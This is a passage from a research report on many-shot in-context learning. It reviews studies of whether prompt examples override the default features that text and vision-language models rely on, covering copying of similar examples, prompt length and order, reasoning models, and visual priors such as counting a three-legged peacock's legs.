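Accuracy can rise with the number of examples even if the model never learns a general rule. Suppose subject matter determines the label, and the model copies the label of the review in the prompt that most resembles the new one. With four examples, the closest match to a positive restaurant review might be a positive film review, labelled 1. With 200 examples, the prompt probably contains another positive restaurant review, labelled 0, that is much closer. Copying that label would raise the model's feature accuracy for subject matter.

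Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, argue that long prompts help mainly in this way. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 7B that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

Much of that gain comes from showing the model labels it has not yet seen, rather than from overriding a preference. In a task with 151 labels, ten examples can show at most ten of them. Bertsch and colleagues also tested two stronger models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 examples of the 151-label task. Their accuracy levelled off fairly early, and some of the improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels.

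Bertsch and colleagues tested the copying explanation by restricting which examples could exchange information. They divided the prompt into blocks and let the examples in each block use only that block, the two before it and the first block in the prompt. The model could still use every example when it classified the new query. On a task with 77 kinds of banking query, blocks of 50 examples achieved 95% of the accuracy of an unrestricted prompt. The model therefore did not need to combine information across all the examples before it saw the new query.

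This makes copying plausible but does not rule out the Bayesian account. A learner that took a little evidence from each example and added it up at the end would also do well under these restrictions, because the log-odds formula only sums contributions and requires no information to pass between distant examples.

#### Removing the most similar examples

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested the same idea by removing examples. For each prompt, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the new item or the 10% least similar, and compared the model's performance. They repeated this at seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and averaged the ratio:

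$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\text{lengths}} \frac{\text{performance without the least similar examples}}{\text{performance without the most similar examples}}$$

If a model scores 80% without the least similar examples and 60% without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.33. A ratio near 1 means similar examples matter no more than others.

Classification tasks had high ratios, while mathematics, summarisation and most other reasoning tasks were close to 1. Removing the most similar examples might also have removed the only examples of the correct label, so Zou and colleagues ran a second test that replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Classification still had the higher ratios.

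Results on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash fit this pattern. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the two models up to 200 example questions, each labeled as one of 50 types. When they chose the examples most similar to each new question, accuracy hardly changed after the first 50, but with randomly chosen examples it kept rising, especially between 150 and 200. A random set needs to be larger before it is likely to include a close match.

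The persona experiments are also classification tasks, so copying could have contributed to their curves. The prompts contained up to 128 of a persona's 1,000 statements, and some probably resembled the statement being tested. Removing the closest matches and remeasuring the curves would show how much of the rise depended on them.

#### A prompt where copying gives the wrong answer

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying and following the rule give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, gives three of the four possible combinations, and asks for the fourth.

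| Description and word | Correct form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

Combining the endings for "big" and "many" gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings from the nearest example, "big one zud", gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so a model can't answer from memory.

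Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the pair's combined probability, eight gave it no more than 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B followed the rule.

Preventing a model from copying did not teach it the rule. When Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model, they penalised the attention heads that favoured copying until those heads gave almost no attention to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form. Models did produce it after training on documents that defined endings and then included questions about them. Similarly, Warstadt and colleagues found that some RoBERTa models stopped relying on title case without learning the verb rule.

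These prompts contain only a few lines, so the result does not show what happens with hundreds of examples. The design could still be adapted to long prompts. For the reviews, an experimenter could include many positive film reviews labelled 1, negative restaurant reviews labelled 0 and positive restaurant reviews labelled 0, but no negative film reviews. A model that had learned to label by subject would label a negative film review 1, while one that copied from the most similar negative review would answer 0. An answer of 0 would not be proof of copying, though, because the rule "1 only for positive film reviews" also fits all the examples and predicts 0.

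### Where more examples stop helping

More examples can also make a model worse. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several small models with up to 1,024 examples. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Task | 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 16.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
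| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 29.8% | 31.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% | Out of memory |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 45.6% | 30.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | Out of memory |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (MathQA) | 1.2% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 23.2% | Out of memory |

*Share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, by number of examples.*

The model's accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on QNLI between 256 and 1,024 examples, and by more than half on MathQA between 256 and 512. A researcher who tested a new rule only at the longest length might conclude that the model couldn't learn it, even if a shorter prompt would have worked.

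The low scores at the start have a different cause. CoLA and QNLI each have two possible answers, so guessing between them would score about 50%. With no examples, the model scored about 20% or less, which suggests that many of its answers were not in the required form. The early gains therefore come partly from learning the answer format and partly from learning the task.

No one prompt length suits every model or task, so Ou and colleagues add examples until the model's confidence in its answer appears high enough. Their full method, which also puts the most relevant examples first, scored 82.5% with Qwen2.5 7B on QNLI, better than any of the fixed lengths they tested.

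#### Length in tokens

The amount of text may matter more than the number of examples. Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On tasks where similar examples matter most, all the models improved as prompts grew to about 16,000 tokens. The Mistral and Jamba models began to decline after 32,000 tokens, and the Llama 3.1 models after 64,000. Two of the larger models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, declined most steeply. On tasks that depended on the whole set of examples, many models did poorly on much shorter prompts, and all of them got worse between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

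The number of examples that fit in a given number of tokens depends on their length. A banking query with its label averaged 13 tokens, so about 2,400 of them fit in 32,000 tokens. Worked mathematics problems averaged between 186 and 408 tokens, depending on the topic, so only about 80 to 170 would fit. A hundred full-length film reviews could also take up about 32,000 tokens and reach the lengths at which an older model's performance falls. Zou and colleagues repeated examples when a dataset ran out, so some of their longest prompts contained less new information than prompts of the same length without repeats.

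By contrast, Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant decline at higher example counts on any of their tasks. Both results can hold because the models and tasks were different, but a decline at one length on one model is therefore not a general limit on long prompts.

#### Order

Long prompts can make classification less sensitive to the order of the examples. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. A crossover count measured in a long prompt should therefore depend less on how the examples happen to be ordered.

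Grouping the examples by label made little difference in short prompts, but with 1,169 examples of the 151-label task, it lowered the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by 25.7 percentage points. Examples seem to be most useful when they are near examples with other labels. Someone who pasted all the film reviews and then all the restaurant reviews into a long prompt could lose accuracy just because of that order.

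In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions, arranged in five different orders. As they added examples, results varied more between orders on mathematics problems and questions about detective stories, but the variation stayed low on classification. Arranging 64 solutions so that each led smoothly to the next raised accuracy on one mathematics task by 5.42 percentage points.

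#### Reasoning models and reasoning examples

Chung and colleagues found that adding more worked solutions to the prompt generally helped models trained to reason at length before answering, such as QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse as the number of solutions rose.

Qwen3 14B scored 66.2% on geometry problems with 16 example solutions in its prompt. With 128, it scored 73.1% and wrote 24% less reasoning before each answer. With the same 128 solutions but its reasoning mode turned off, it scored 65.8%. The examples may have supplied a method that the model otherwise had to work out, but it still needed to reason to apply them.

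Copying cannot easily explain these gains, because on the mathematics and detective tasks, choosing solutions to the most similar questions gave worse results than choosing solutions to the least similar ones. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a close match may lead the model to use the wrong one.

None of these tests gave the model a wrong default to overcome. They are still relevant to feature choice because most of the evidence on defaults comes from models that answer immediately. A reasoning model could test both "subject matter decides" and "sentiment decides" against each example before answering. It might then abandon its default after one or two examples that clearly distinguish the two rules, which would make long prompts unnecessary.

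#### Prompting compared with training on the same examples

If adding examples to a long prompt stops improving performance on a task, the extra examples may contain no new useful information, or the model may be unable to use it. Bornschein and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on 23 difficult tasks, using the same pool of examples for both.

| Gemma 2 model | Prompting, 30 examples available | Prompting, about 150 available | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, about 150 |
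|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| 9B | 57.1% | 56.6% | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| 27B | 64.6% | 64.2% | 62.6% | 72.6% |

*Average accuracy. For prompting, the figures use the best-performing number of examples, up to 100.*

Using five times as many examples barely improved prompting, but it improved fine-tuning by between 10 and 23 percentage points. The additional examples therefore contained useful information that these models could not extract from a prompt. On a separate set of 11 language tasks, prompting often improved with up to 10 or 20 examples, then levelled off. Neither result measures a switch between two rules, which may take far less information than learning a difficult task.

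In short prompts, a model sometimes does best with no examples at all. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested zero to eight examples on a task with four news topics. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples, Gemini Flash Lite with two, and Llama 3.3 70B with none. Llama's score, which balances missed and mistaken labels, fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, then rose to 0.79 with five. Two examples can show only two of the four topics, which may have biased the model towards them. The examples were also grouped by topic and came from a single fixed set, so another selection might have given different results.

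### Training that increases reliance on the prompt

How readily a model gives up its default also depends on the contexts it saw in training. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight short background passages, which in one version were all about the question's subject and supported the right answer, and in another were all about an unrelated subject.

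The experimenters then tested the models on new questions with no passages, with passages supporting the right answer, and with passages supporting a wrong one.

| Model | Training passages | No passages | Supporting passages | Misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Unrelated | 28.6% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Relevant | 23.2% | 73.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Unrelated | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
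| Qwen3 14B | Relevant | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

*Accuracy averaged over the four subjects.*

Training with relevant passages made both models better at using good information and more vulnerable to bad information. They also did worse when they had to rely on knowledge stored in their weights. The larger model changed less, but it still lost 14.5 percentage points on questions with misleading passages. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model stores less information in its weights when the context supplies that information during training.

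A second experiment came closer to testing a conflict between demonstrations and a default. It used very small models, of up to 7.5 million parameters, trained on tasks such as reversing a string or flipping every bit in a binary number. Each training prompt contained demonstrations of the task's rule. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one.

On the string and bit tasks, models trained with more demonstrations per prompt relied more on the demonstrations at test time. When the demonstrations were wrong, their performance approached chance, which shows that they had stopped applying the rule from training but not that they had adopted the new one. On two arithmetic tasks, the number of demonstrations in training made little difference. Uzunoglu and colleagues think the effect arises when using the demonstrations is easier than learning the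 rule itself.

The change appears to be concentrated in the attention layers, which carry information from the prompt. The experimenters fine-tuned two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with relevant passages, updating only the attention layers in one and only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, in the other. When given misleading passages, the version with updated attention layers had an accuracy 12 points lower.

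A low crossover count is therefore not always desirable. Training a model to follow a user's disambiguating examples more quickly could also make it quicker to follow mislabelled ones. Long prompts can weaken behaviour instilled by safety training.

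## Vision-language models shown examples that contradict their expectations

Experiments on text often don't show whether a model ignores a feature because it can't detect that feature or because it prefers another, as with text-davinci-002 and final punctuation. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, make the two explanations easier to separate, because an experimenter can change one detail of a picture and leave the rest alone. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models examples that left open whether shape or colour mattered. The models generally favoured shape, and the preference tended to be stronger when the examples were images than when they were text.

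Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether examples can override a visual default. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 16 examples greatly improved answers about images that break expectations. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) found that five examples almost never made a model use the intended part of an image. Both studies tested open models, nearly all with fewer than 40 billion parameters.

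### Counting the legs of a three-legged peacock

A vision-language model often answers "2" when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock has. It has probably recognised the bird and recalled the usual number instead of counting the legs in the picture. Wang and colleagues tested whether examples could change this by showing models pictures of other animals, each paired with the number of legs visible.

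The experimenters built five tasks of this kind, with 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones. The models had to count an animal's legs, name its colour, name the shape of a traffic sign, say which way an object faced, or say where one object was relative to another. The same image generator produced both sets of images, so a difference in style could not explain the results. Each prompt contained between 0 and 32 examples, and the experimenters averaged the results over ten sets of examples for each number of examples.

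With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on altered images and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image.

| Task | 4B, altered | 8B, altered | 32B, altered | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
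|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Object direction | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

*Change in the accuracy of Qwen3-VL models from 0 to 16 examples, in percentage points. For animal colour at 32B, another passage of the study gives a rise from 70.0% to 96.7%, which is larger than the gain shown here.*

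The 4B and 8B models gained much less, and the 8B model got worse on two tasks. A control test suggests that the smallest models hardly use the answers in the examples. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 examples of simple abstract images, the 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while a 2B model's fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues found a similar effect of model size when they reversed the labels.

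The gains were not specific to Qwen3-VL. At around 30 billion parameters, all five model families improved on the ordinary and altered images combined.

| Model | Gain | With 16 examples | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | +30.3 | 74.5% | 44.1% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | +18.3 | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +15.5 | 64.7% | 49.1% |
| Gemma-4 31B | +11.5 | 86.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +9.7 | 79.6% | 69.9% |

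*Gains are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.*

Qwen3-VL 32B counted the legs on altered animals correctly 4.2% of the time with no examples and 35.8% with 16, a large gain that still left it wrong most of the time. Gemma-4 31B improved from 21.3% to 70.1%. Results also depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. Gemma's overall counting accuracy averaged 76.4%, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points across sets of examples.

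### About half the examples were ambiguous

In their main prompts, Wang and colleagues balanced ordinary and altered images wherever possible. A normal dog labelled "4" is an ambiguous example because it fits both "count the legs in the picture" and "give the usual number". A five-legged dog labelled "5" is disambiguating because it fits only the first rule. A prompt with 16 examples would contain about eight of each, the same number and share that Si and colleagues used on GPT-3. Wang and colleagues do not describe the ordinary images as ambiguous; that interpretation is original to this report.

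The share of disambiguating examples was probably lower for object direction, where every altered image showed an object facing up or down and the experimenters balanced the examples across six directions. With 16 examples, between four and eight would have been disambiguating, a mixing ratio of 25% to 50%. This task still produced the 235B model's largest gain. Part of that gain may have come from seeing "up" and "down" used as answers, although the question already listed them as options.

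On this reading, the larger models moved towards the visible answer even though about half the examples in each prompt did not favour it over the expected one. Wang and colleagues also increased the number of disambiguating examples while keeping their share roughly constant, which few experiments on text do. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. Because the share did not vary, we can't tell whether eight altered images alone would work better or worse than eight altered images mixed with eight ordinary ones.

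The ordinary images may even have helped, because a normal dog labelled "4" contradicts the rule "give any number except the usual one". If every animal in the prompt had an unusual number of legs, the examples would also fit that rule.

Some of the improvement did not require examples that contradicted an expectation. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 32B several kinds of examples before asking it the same questions about animals' legs.

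| The 16 examples | Accuracy on counting legs |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
| Blank images in place of the animals | 28.4% |

Examples showing plain shapes produced about half the gain, even though shapes have no usual number and so cannot show that an expectation about animals is wrong. They may have helped by making it clear that the task was to count, which resembles the task recognition that Pan and colleagues found in text models. The other half of the gain came only when the examples showed animals.

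Stating the expectation in words did little to weaken the effect of the examples. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question lowered accuracy with no examples from 33.0% to 28.9%. With 16 examples, accuracy reached 51.0% with the sentence and 53.7% without it.

### When the visual skill is weak

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can bring out a visual skill the model already has but do not reliably improve a poor one. To check that recognising the animal caused errors, they blocked the parts of the image that Qwen3-VL 32B represented internally as, for example, "peacock". With no examples in the prompt, this raised its counting accuracy from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 28.2%. The model could therefore count legs correctly in some images it had previously got wrong.

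Examples helped less when an altered animal had four or five legs, which are harder to count. The experimenters then asked about images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which no number is more usual than another. Examples helped with some numbers of shapes but not others, and for 10 or 15 shapes the model did worse with examples than without them.

The same weakness could explain why the two largest models got 6 to 7 points worse at counting legs on ordinary animals. Recalling the usual number always gives the right answer for these animals, so a model that switches to the intended rule of counting can lose accuracy when it miscounts.

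*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that showed models birds and mammals with one extra leg, found less benefit from examples. Wang and colleagues, who took many of their animals from that paper, attribute this to its using too few examples, with too little variety in the answers.

### Two objects in one picture

Gavrikov and colleagues combined pictures of different objects into one image, for example a car in the top half and a clock in the bottom half. They then asked the model "Which option best describes the image?", without naming a property to consider. The model answered with a single letter from a list of 16 lettered object names, and the order of the letters changed each time.

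There were seven kinds of conflict. Three concerned position (left or right, top or bottom, foreground or background), and one paired a pictured object with a mismatched word written over it. The others hid objects in separate colour channels, in coarse and fine detail, or in amplitude and phase, two mathematical components of an image.

The experimenters tested examples on four models with about 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five examples, all with the correct letter belonging to the object in the intended position or component. In prompts meant to favour the top, for instance, every answer named the object in the top half. No object in the examples appeared in the test image, so every example was disambiguating and none could be copied. The experimenters also tried direct instructions, using another model to search for effective wording.

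| Intended part of the image | Neutral question | Direct instruction | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 61.9% | 99.8% | 56.1% |
| Right | 38.1% | 100.0% | 46.6% |
| Top | 48.9% | 99.9% | 4.6% |
| Bottom | 51.1% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Written word | 10.8% | 99.6% | 6.5% |
| Background | 44.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| Fine detail | 57.9% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| Blue channel | 10.0% | 12.9% | 10.3% |
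| Amplitude | 0.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

*How often Gemma-4-E4B chose the object in the intended part, among answers that named an object in the image.*

Gemma-4-E4B chose the bottom object 95.4% of the time, whether the examples favoured the bottom or the top. Adding examples greatly changed its behaviour, but which answers they contained made no difference. A study that tested only examples favouring the bottom would have reported that five were enough to make the model follow them.

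Comparing the two opposite sets of examples is therefore more informative than comparing either with the neutral question. This comparison shows that the answers in the examples had some effect in other cases. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word 39.1% of the time when the examples favoured the word and 21.0% when they favoured the object. The difference for the same model was about 10 percentage points on left and right. For foreground, colour, fine detail and amplitude, the difference was close to zero in every model.

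Direct instructions worked far better when the conflict was between halves of the image or between an object and a word than in the other conflicts. When asked which option best described the top half, all four models chose the top object at least 99.9% of the time. With instructions for the other conflicts, the four models chose the foreground or background object between 53.5% and 75.7% of the time, and the amplitude object at most 3.5% of the time.

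### Detecting a cue, inferring the rule and using it

Gavrikov and colleagues tested which of these cues the models could detect by training probes to identify the objects in each image from the models' internal activations. They trained a probe at every layer, from the image encoder to the language model.

| Conflict | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left or right, top or bottom, object or word | 96–99% |
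| Foreground or background | Up to 86% |
| Coarse or fine detail | Up to 72% |
| Amplitude or phase | Up to 62% |
| Red, green or blue channel | Up to 49% |

Instructions failed mostly on the conflicts where the probes also did worst. But a low probe score does not prove that a model cannot detect a cue, because these probes could find only information that a weighted sum of the activations reveals. The experimenters also trained a few extra vectors and inserted them into the image encoders of two of the models, leaving the models' own weights unchanged. This brought the foreground or background object to at least 96.9%, compared with at most 68.4% from instructions on the same models. The models could therefore use information about depth that neither instructions nor examples had made them use.

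The amplitude tests are the best evidence that examples cannot make a model use a cue it does not detect. Any image can be broken down into overlapping wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). An image that combines the amplitudes of a shark picture with the phases of a clock picture looks like a clock. People in the study named the phase object in 97.4% of their valid answers. Examples, instructions and the additional trained vectors all failed to make the models choose the amplitude object.

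In an appendix, Gavrikov and colleagues gave the models the same five examples and asked them to describe each image and state the rule behind the answers. Another language model classified the replies, which showed three kinds of failure.

- **The model did not detect the cue.** In the amplitude conflict, the models described only the phase object. When the examples favoured amplitude, they often concluded that the given answers were wrong.
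- **The model did not infer the rule.** In the foreground, colour and detail conflicts, the models mostly described all the objects but named the right rule no more than 5% of the time. They suggested rules such as choosing the most prominent object.
- **The model did not apply the rule.** The models identified the written-word rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations but chose the word in only 2.5% to 39.1% of their actual answers. Gemma-4-12B usually stated the top or bottom rule correctly and then chose the bottom object whichever rule the examples followed.

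Tamkin and colleagues had found the opposite problem, in which models used a rule they could not state. The comparison here slightly favours stating the rule over using it. When asked for the rule, the models were told that a consistent one existed and could describe each example first, whereas in the main test they had to answer immediately with a single letter.

*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a similar gap in models asked to find the odd one out among coloured shapes. The question didn't specify whether shape or colour mattered, but four examples showed which one did. In the middle layers, the models linked each example's answer to the right object in its picture, even when they then got the new question wrong. They did not reliably carry that information over to the new image.

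### Why the results differ

Examples worked better for Wang and colleagues even though a smaller share of them were disambiguating, about 50% against 100% for Gavrikov and colleagues, so that share cannot explain the difference. Model size explains part of it. Both studies tested Gemma-4-E4B, and Wang and colleagues found that even 16 examples hardly helped it. Its accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less on counting, colour and shape, rose by 5.7 points on direction and fell by 9.2 on spatial relations. The large gains came from models with at least 27 billion parameters, and Gavrikov and colleagues did not try examples on any models that large.

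Another difference is whether the question names the relevant property. "How many legs does this animal have?" does, so the examples only have to show that the model should look at the image instead of relying on memory. "Which option best describes the image?" mentions neither top nor bottom, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. Directly naming the top half in the instructions had an effect that five examples did not, which supports this explanation.

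Examples can sometimes supply what the question leaves out, at least in larger models. In separate prompts, Wang and colleagues asked for the colour of "the target shape" without saying that the target was always the circle. Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 52.5% to 84.5%. When the hidden target was the red object and the question asked for its shape, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 64.2%. Both questions named the property to report, colour or shape, so these results do not show that examples could have taught the same model to choose the top half.

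The shuffled letters may also have made the examples harder to learn from. To use an example, a model had to match the letter to an object name, find that object in the image and notice where it was. The letters did not stop the models from following a direct instruction, so any harm must have come from making the rule harder to infer or apply. Gavrikov and colleagues tested unshuffled letters, but only with the neutral question. Wang and colleagues used numbers and words as answers. In Wang and Li's task, the answers were words such as "grey" or "star", which show directly whether colour or shape matters. With four examples, accuracy on images rose from 43.6–48.0% to 63.6–78.8% in four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

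A separate test shows that using words as answers and adding more examples is not always enough. In one task from *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models saw rows of five different shapes and had to name the second. Each example named the correct shape, and because all five shapes differed, this ruled out every other position.

| Model and input | 16 examples, rule not stated | Rule stated, no examples |
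|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, images | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, images | 31% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | 51% | 100% |

The models also did badly when the shapes were written out as words, so poor vision cannot be the main reason for their errors. As with top and bottom, they could follow a stated rule about position but often failed to work it out from examples.

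Reasoning made a large difference in the same study. Across five tasks with images, GPT-5.4 scored 59.4% with 16 examples. Telling the model to work out the rule the examples shared, without stating that rule, raised the score to 73.6%, and also letting it reason before answering raised the score to 99.0%. For the Qwen model, the instruction alone lowered the score from 38.2% to 34.2%, but adding reasoning raised it to 61.8%. Gavrikov and colleagues did not let models reason when testing them with examples, which may be why models that could state the rule did not follow it. Reasoning does not help on every task, though, and Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it.

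Difficulty detecting the cue explains the models' failure on amplitude and perhaps on colour channels. It doesn't explain their failure on top and bottom or written words, because the models could detect those cues and follow instructions about them.

The number of examples remains the least tested explanation, because Gavrikov and colleagues only used prompts with five. The results for written words suggest that five may sometimes have been too few. If the two opposite sets of examples shifted Gemma-4-12B's log odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the log-odds formula implies that the model would choose the word half the time after about 10 examples with no discount, or about 20 with α at 0.5. This is this report's own extrapolation from a single prompt length. It gives no reason to expect that more examples would change Gemma-4-E4B's answers on top and bottom, where reversing the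 examples' answers had no measurable effect.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by repeating the top and bottom test on a model of about 30 billion parameters with 5, 16 and 32 examples, using letters as answers and then object names at each count. Each condition would need one run with examples favouring the top and another with examples favouring the bottom, because with only one of these, a general shift towards one half could be mistaken for learning.
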